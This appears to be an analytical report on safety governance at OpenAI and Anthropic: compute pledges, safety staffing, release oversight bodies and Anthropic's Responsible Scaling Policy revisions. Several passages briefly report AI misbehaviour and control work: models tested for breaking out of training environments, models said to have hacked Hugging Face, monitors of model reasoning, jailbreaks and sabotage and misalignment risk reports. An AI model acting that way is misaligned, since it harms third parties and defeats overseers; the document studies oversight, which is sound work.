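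In September 2024 OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Its job, according to Data Phoenix, was to explain the company's mission to staff and the public and check that internal operations were consistent with it. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company called the change routine and said the members would do similar work elsewhere, but did not say where, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*. Because the team was hardly a replacement for Superalignment, its closure should not be counted as the loss of a third safety research team.

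By late 2026 OpenAI organised much of its safety work around the stages of a model's development and use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Staff also study how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning, and have teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the company's training environment.

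Some of this continues Superalignment's 2023 plan, which included using AI systems to evaluate other AI systems and searching automatically for problematic behaviour. So part of the work moved, and safety checks now reach further into training than they did in 2023. They mostly concern models that OpenAI already has, the approach Altman and Brockman defended in 2024. It is much less clear what became of the long-range project to build an automated alignment researcher and solve the alignment problem by 2027.

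### What companies disclose about safety's share

More recent figures from other companies are also hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July had gone to safety. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni) puts the share at 12 per cent for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic called the figures conservative because, when computing power served safety and capability equally, it counted that power as capability work.

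These percentages leave out the computing power that serves customers. If research took half of Anthropic's total, for example, 6 per cent of research would be only 3 per cent of everything. The percentages therefore cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 20 per cent, which was a share of all the computing power it had secured. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, missed this distinction and reported the same figures as 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's "computing resources" going to "safety monitoring". OpenAI's 20 per cent figure from August 2026, reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, is a different measure, the extra computing needed to monitor models.

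Estimates of safety staff are even rougher. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, published in March 2026, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. That was a little over 3 per cent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but gave no figures, and Anthropic argued that safety work was spread across its key teams. The count predates Anthropic's staff transfers that autumn.

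### A promise that outsiders could check

For outsiders to check such a promise, a company would first have to say what total the percentage is measured against. Twenty per cent of all computing power used each quarter, including what serves customers, would grow with the company, while 20 per cent of what it had in July 2023 would not. The company would also need a rule for what counts as safety work, since that overlaps with capability research. Anthropic counts work shared evenly between the two as capability, which is a good rule because it removes an easy way to inflate the safety figure.

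The promise would need a schedule as well. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model's baseline, when the extra computing for safety comes from customers, it is better to use it early, because knowledge gained early lowers later risk. In one scenario, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, but the benefit of acting early is a reason not to leave most of a four-year promise to the last year. Gan also finds that a lab loses little by committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability, so a company could sensibly fix a minimum in advance.

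To keep such a promise, a company would have to give someone the authority to release the chips and the duty to explain any shortfall. At OpenAI, by Kahn's account, the alignment team had to request computing power from the people who were also responsible for the rest of the research programme. The team lost its only effective advocate when Sutskever stopped working. A named executive who answered to the board for the 20 per cent would have made the promise less dependent on internal politics.

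Finally, someone outside the company would need to see the records. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to its systems and data, monitor figures like its safety share. Outsiders can use the method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) to estimate the total computing power each leading developer uses, including what it rents, but they cannot see how a company divides that power between safety and capability research.

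OpenAI's promise lacked most of this, so the five questions can be answered only in part. OpenAI wrote the rule before any dispute over chips. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI did not keep to it once other teams wanted the same computing power, and had given up little to keep it by May 2024. There is no sign that the promise changed a model, a release date or the pace of capability work. OpenAI paused some training in 2026, but that was after its models had hacked the start-up Hugging Face, not to free computing power for this promise. The case looks most like decoupling on computing power, but less so on staff, since OpenAI built a team of researchers and let them publish.

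## Who can stop a release: OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI publicly promised its alignment team computing power, but nobody could make the company provide it. A rule against releasing dangerous models has the same weakness unless someone can enforce it when the company would rather sell the model. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company is responsible for enforcement. At Anthropic, the board is responsible, and an independent trust elects most of the directors.

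In both companies, the chief executive normally decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or someone they name also appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can reject its recommendations. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, the chief executive decides together with a responsible scaling officer, a staff member who carries out and interprets the policy and approves decisions on development and release.

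| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, who draft a risk report |
| Decide | Chief executive or a person they name | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
| Overrule | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, or its board | The board, most of whose members the trust can elect and remove |
| What directors may weigh on safety | The mission only | Investors' returns, the people affected and the company's public purpose |

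### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board governed the whole company, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November they fired Altman. They said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that they had lost confidence in his leadership, but they gave no example.

Altman was back five days later. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff had campaigned for his return. The staff held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion, and the firing put that value at risk. Most of them had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

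It is unclear how much the dispute was about safety. A law firm reviewed the episode for the new board, and OpenAI said in its March 2024 summary that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because the directors may have concluded that they could not supervise safety through someone they didn't believe, even if they had no dangerous model in mind.

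So the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a board blocked one model and explained why. It does show that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power when researchers and customers can leave with him. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* described companies that had built entirely on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, looking for a backup. If the directors had held out, they might have kept their authority but lost most of the company's staff and customers.

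Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring effort to Altman's removal and return. The company's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

### A committee with the power to halt

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September, Altman left the committee and OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board that could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the four-member committee, which includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command.

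OpenAI can no longer quietly abolish a committee it created, though companies usually can. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

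The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions Delaware obtained, and OpenAI agreed to similar ones in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The nonprofit keeps control of the company, including the sole power to appoint its directors. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit and can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. This matters because OpenAI writes those thresholds itself, and the committee could still block a release if management set one too loosely.

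The memorandum also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Preparedness Framework from six months earlier gave the committee only "visibility" and the ability to review decisions, although the memorandum describes the approval right as existing practice. A contract between the nonprofit and the company sets out how the right works. OpenAI has to give that contract to California's attorney general, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish it.

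Under a further condition, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned over the restructuring, welcomed this as a "critical foundational requirement". On paper, the condition is stricter than Anthropic's rule, under which directors balance investors' interests against other aims even on safety. It comes close to replacing the old priority, since money would no longer count in these decisions.

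But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and a director could sincerely believe that this requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals. Such a director could approve a risky release without considering shareholders. The rule therefore excludes shareholders' interests as an argument for speed but still allows the most popular argument, the one about rivals.

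### Gaps in the conditions

The committee has express power to halt "the release of models or AI systems". It also oversees how OpenAI develops models and can require safety measures in that work, but neither attorney general's conditions mention stopping a training run. It is unclear whether "release" includes giving a model to OpenAI's own researchers.

The nonprofit and company boards may also share most of their members, since only the committee's chair and one other nonprofit director have to stay off the company's board. Directors who sit on both must take annual training on their separate duties, to remind them that they serve the mission. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

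The committee still depends on management's candour. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever information its directors receive, which is a real improvement on 2023. If management withholds something from the directors, though, this right won't get it to Kolter either. The committee can demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for, and the reports come from the managers whose decisions it is checking.

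The attorneys general can help with some of this. California's gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or mission, and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the major changes, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Senior people from the company must be available to meet with the office every quarter. But no clause specifically requires OpenAI to report when the committee approves or blocks a model.

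### Whether the committee has ever used its power

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the committee has ever intervened in a release. In an Associated Press interview soon after the restructuring, carried in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

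The obvious candidate since then is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September 2026, though neither of two news accounts of the delay mentions the committee. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explains the decision.

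OpenAI's committee may have acted in private. Managers may also hold back models they expect it to refuse, in which case it would be working well without ever rejecting one. Outsiders can't distinguish that from a committee that approves everything. OpenAI could help by publishing how many times a year the committee delays a model or demands changes, which need not reveal anything about the models.

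Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. November 2023 is a partial exception, because the nonprofit's board acted against the head of the business, but it lost. Weissman's point about evidence still holds for the committee, whose secrecy makes it very hard to rebut.

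### How Anthropic's trust would stop a model

Anthropic's seven founders, all former OpenAI employees, designed a less direct form of control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, used to elect directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number of directors the trust elects was to rise gradually, with increases tied to dates and to the amount of money Anthropic had raised. In December 2023 the trust chose one director out of five, and it can now elect and remove a majority.

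During OpenAI's crisis, worried clients and investors asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. A spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. This reassured customers because it meant the trust had less power than OpenAI's board. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed the trust, thought a similar crisis was possible.

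Hadfield's view looks better now that the trust can choose most of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms that the trust still cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. But the directors can, and the trust can replace most of them.

Anthropic's trust is much better suited to changing the company's direction over a year than to stopping an imminent release. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve a risk report and any plans that follow from it, and only then send their decision to the board and the trust. If the trustees objected, they would have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace some of them and wait for the new board to act. By then, customers might have been using the model for weeks.

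The policy contains one real veto. When Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its model adds little to the danger already posed by rivals' models, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This sensibly gives the trust its strongest power where competitive pressure against safety is strongest.

It is unclear how often the veto would apply, because it depends on the argument playing "a major role" in the decision, and the officer who interprets the policy also helps make that decision. Risk reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model. The trust also has no veto over changes to the policy itself. The chief executive and the officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic used this power in February 2026 to loosen its commitment to pause.

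The trust does have one advantage over OpenAI's committee. It can require an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Trustees who doubted what management told them could check it against that review.

They might need it, because few of them are specialists in AI. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health, and the trustees Anthropic has announced since include the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

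### What the stock-market listing changed

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus for a Nasdaq listing. Under the prospectus, the trust keeps its power over the board, and Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, becomes a second centre of control.

| Share class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% on general matters, all together |
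| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not elect |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A vote on limited matters |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it |

Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC, so four of them can direct its 50.1 per cent of the voting rights. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that public investors cannot reach a majority however many shares they buy. The prospectus warns them that this structure makes an unwanted merger or a vote to remove directors harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

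When Anthropic set up the trust, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent, which gave big investors a possible way around it. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. That is safer if the threat comes from Wall Street, but less safe if the founders themselves want to release something the trustees consider dangerous.

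The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. This status excuses Anthropic from having an independent nominating and governance committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The independent trust's power over the board has therefore allowed Anthropic to appoint an executive where most listed companies could not.

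The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan comes from an industry that needs evidence a product is safe before selling it.

### Votes, money and people

The argument for these structures is that shareholders angry about a delayed model can do very little about it. This is true of public investors in Anthropic. The company warns them in its prospectus that it may make decisions that hurt the value of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

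However, the investors who helped bring Altman back had no vote on OpenAI's nonprofit board either. Microsoft did not need a vote because it could hire OpenAI's staff. Most of what is new in Anthropic's prospectus is extra protection against shareholders' votes, which would not have changed what happened at OpenAI that week.

itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, asks who could make Anthropic put off its next training run and considers five candidates: the company's own policy, its customers, the partners who finance its computing, its public shareholders and the trust. The essay rules out the first four and leaves the trust as an open question. This seems roughly right for training, where the money mostly pushes the other way. The Wall Street Journal, as thezvi quotes it, reported that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts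 it cannot cancel. It has to pay whether or not it trains anything.

Anthropic could meet these bills and still hold back one model for several months while it went on selling the others, but a long halt across the whole company would be much harder to pay for. Spread evenly, the $450 billion comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, enough to cover two to three years of those payments if it had no revenue and no other costs. Thezvi puts the company's total computing commitments at nearer $800 billion. Over the same period, that would cut the coverage to between one and two years, which is still longer than a delay of several months.

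The staff's position is harder to predict. OpenAI's employees defeated their own board in 2023, but in 2026 its researchers raised the concerns that held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Employees who can leave for a rival have a great deal of power to support or defeat a board, and they are more likely to side with one that names a specific danger than with one that fires a popular chief executive and won't say why. Customers probably care most about continuity, and a late model disturbs them much less than a company that might disappear over a weekend.

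The power to halt a single release is easier to use than the power to fire a chief executive, because everyone can accept a halted release more easily. OpenAI's committee has this narrower power under an agreement with a state. Anthropic's trust has it only for one kind of argument and otherwise has to work through the board.

Only some of the five questions can be answered here. No public evidence shows that the committee or the trust has changed what either company trained or released. Both companies put these powers in writing before any known case for using them, although OpenAI's followed a crisis and became binding under pressure from two states. The firing of Altman is the only decision known to have put a company's business at risk, and OpenAI reversed it after five days. A halt on release at OpenAI would not by itself stop training, so capability work could continue.

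## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

A company can make it less likely that its board will have to overrule its managers by promising in advance when it will pause. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and withdrew it in February 2026. No model is known to have forced a pause in between, but the policy's history shows how Anthropic treated a strict rule as its models came closer to the point where the rule would constrain the company.

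### The promise and its exceptions

The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the one below. If a model reached a defined capability, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic had to apply the next level's stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but had deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

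The commitment to pause applied if safeguards were not ready in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions to its commitments. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Version 2.0, of October 2024, greatly widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. It would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation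 to the US government. Williams and Freund conclude that all the policy's commitments were conditional in principle.

### Early revisions

Anthropic also used version 2.0 to change rules it had found awkward. It reported four lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced a specified test of autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and Anthropic had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the required sixfold margin of scale between a current model and a dangerous one.

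These failures were small, and Anthropic disclosed them itself. But in at least two cases its remedy included loosening the rule. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, and it made the numerical margin a goal instead of a requirement. Anthropic said the short interval had led teams to test often instead of testing well, which is plausible. The revision also made the policy stricter in one respect by adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

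In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It activated ASL-3 two months later, when the old promise would have required tests for ASL-4. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities do not fall into distinct levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the March revision it also did some of the work that the old promise was meant to ensure, by adding a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and splitting the one for AI research in two.

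### The third safety level

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

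The plan Anthropic published that month included real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. The classifiers are separate models that read users' messages and the main model's answers, and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had earlier described an offline monitoring system in which a small model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Anthropic also planned to require more than one person's approval for access to the model weights, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

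Filters like these can also block legitimate biology work, so Anthropic exempts some vetted users from them. Anthropic said it had put ASL-3 in place at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company" but did not say how much money it spent, how much responses slowed or how many questions were wrongly refused. The activation is good evidence that the rule changed a release, but weaker evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice to follow it.

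On 14 May, shortly before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard. ASL-3 already did not require Anthropic to keep out "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, than from theft. It also reasoned that only a few employees might be capable of theft.

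That argument is weaker than it looks, because one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model. The timing also counts against the change, because Anthropic made it just before the standard was due to apply to a new model, Opus 4. But nobody outside the company knows whether it could have met the older version of the standard, so the revision does not prove that Opus 4 would otherwise have been late.

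### A threshold two weeks from deletion

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to another threshold, a model able to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

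Two weeks later Anthropic replaced its policy and set a much higher threshold, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case at any level.

Anthropic had already published a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which covers much of the same material. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. So the company was doing most of this work voluntarily, but it gave up the obligation to do it just as that obligation was about to apply.

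### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, does not include the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. In the table, RAND's level 4 is a security standard from a research organisation, meant to protect model weights from theft by states.

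| What the model could do | What Anthropic plans regardless of rivals | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons, far more damaging than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and tell policymakers about the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
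| Sabotage important work, making a later catastrophe more likely | Describe the model's abilities, its monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Complete ambitious security projects, monitor its own AI development closely and publish the findings | Strong arguments covering hostile states, insiders up to the chief executive, and the AI itself |

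Anthropic itself mostly promises effort and disclosure, while the recommendations call for evidence of a result. Anthropic was supposed to stop training under the old policy if it failed to produce that result, but now it has to describe the gap in public. According to Williams and Freund, it also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without giving a reason.

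Version 3.0 replaces the pause with two new kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with dates, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover every public model and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. In each report Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, so risks that could once have required a pause are now weighed against benefits.

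An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism of the company as long as they keep its secrets.

### When Anthropic would still have to delay

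In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model above the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no rival is close. It must then hold back development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can already make such an argument. It must then wait until it matches their safety. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily a delay.

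A company has less to lose by waiting in these situations, because it has either a long lead or equally careful rivals. The first duty ends once Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. Neither duty applies in a close race with less careful developers, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. OpenAI has a competitor clause too, but Anthropic's goes further in making the duty to delay depend on what rivals are doing.

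### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument for removing the rule is about collective action. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" when it removed the rule.

Anthropic also wrote that unclear test results had made the thresholds less useful than it had hoped. It had expected that crossing one would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but its case was weak because it was unsure whether its models had crossed one. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that meeting its top security standard,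 level 5, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

The example does not quite fit the change. Level 5 may well be out of reach, but Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic moved level 4, the equivalent of the old ASL-4 security standard, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. To justify that move, Anthropic would need to show that level 4 was also impossible, or so expensive that it would lose its place at the frontier, and it did neither in its announcement.

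Williams and Freund describe a better argument for dropping the commitment to pause. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. Without that commitment, Anthropic should be able to report dangers more honestly.

### Moving thresholds

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and those revisions offer a partial test of that argument. In April, it made clear in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it wanted. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews. The most important changes were to the thresholds.

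Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crosses the automated-research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would instead improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

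In version 3.1, Anthropic compared this with the progress that would have happened without much help from AI. In version 3.4, released in July, it added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained progress it had seen before AI contributed significantly. Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year and would by now have slowed to threefold, but AI keeps it at ninefold. That is double the rate expected without AI, since 3 × 3 = 9, so it could cross the threshold in version 3.1. It could not cross the threshold in version 3.4, which would require double the earlier rate, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is a poor sign of that. But AI would account for half of the progress in this example, and under version 3.4 the threshold would not be crossed.

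In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" capable attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need. The new wording is stricter in one respect, because it includes weapons about as damaging as COVID-19 and not only far worse ones. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August, Anthropic wrote that its models might provide significant uplift to relevant attackers and yet did not meet the new threshold.

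Crossing the old threshold would have required only wider use of existing protections and some work with policymakers. If Anthropic moved the threshold for convenience, the temptation to do so remained even after it dropped the commitment to pause. But Anthropic may have decided that the original wording described the wrong danger, and it did publish the change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi takes a cynical but fairly generous view, expecting AI companies to rewrite a threshold when crossing it seems harmless and to act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous, whatever the wording. If so, the company's judgment determines what it does, and the threshold has little effect.

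### What the Risk Reports revealed

In its first Risk Report (February 2026), Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, although the policy did not yet require an outside review. It found the evidence inadequate because the staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6.

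This review was useful because METR assessed the quality of the argument separately from the truth of the conclusion. A company can be right about one model for poor reasons, and the same reasoning may fail when applied to the next model.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. The company also had an unreleased model, Model 2, which seemed stronger than anything it sold, and its staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never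 means to release, so keeping Model 2 internal was not clearly a safety decision.

The August report disclosed information damaging to Anthropic. According to The Next Web, the company's bioweapon classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Thezvi lists further failures from the report, including training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and letting agents use sensitive resources without restriction or monitoring. Thezvi had expected little from Risk Reports but changed position after reading this one.

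The contractor gap is the closest thing to decoupling in this case, since the safeguard was in the policy and the product but did not cover a large stream of traffic. How serious the gap was depends on the contractors, because from October 2024 the policy let Anthropic protect internal use and sufficiently trusted users with access controls and monitoring, without the full protections for the general public. A second disclosure is harder to excuse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on a public model in 2026, the same year it promised to keep its protections equally or more robust over time. Anthropic would need to show that other measures made up the difference.

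No outside reviewer has yet checked the August findings at the trust's request. The trustees have been able to demand a review since April but have not done so, which is surprising given that Anthropic recently raised its risk estimate and admitted it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones.

### Whether Anthropic has met its roadmap

Anthropic keeps a dated log of its roadmap goals. Its *Previous goals* preserves their original wording, so readers can compare what the company promised with what it did. Anthropic has not marked any goal as missed.

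| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Report on safer rules for keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | It finished on 29 March, then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Begin experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | It had begun two by 2 April |
| Plan and cost a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | It moved the date to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" the goal with little work on physical security |
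| Policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | It declared the goal met on 8 July |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | It retired the goal on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than its bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | It finished on 6 October 2026 |

The last of these clearly succeeded. Anthropic's automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

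The goal for the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave, looks most like a miss. Anthropic had promised to test its alignment arguments thoroughly against deliberately misaligned models, but admitted that it tested them less extensively than intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had not. That may be a sensible use of staff time. But Anthropic removed the goal 18 days after it was due, with part of it unfinished, and readers who see only the status "retired" would not know this.

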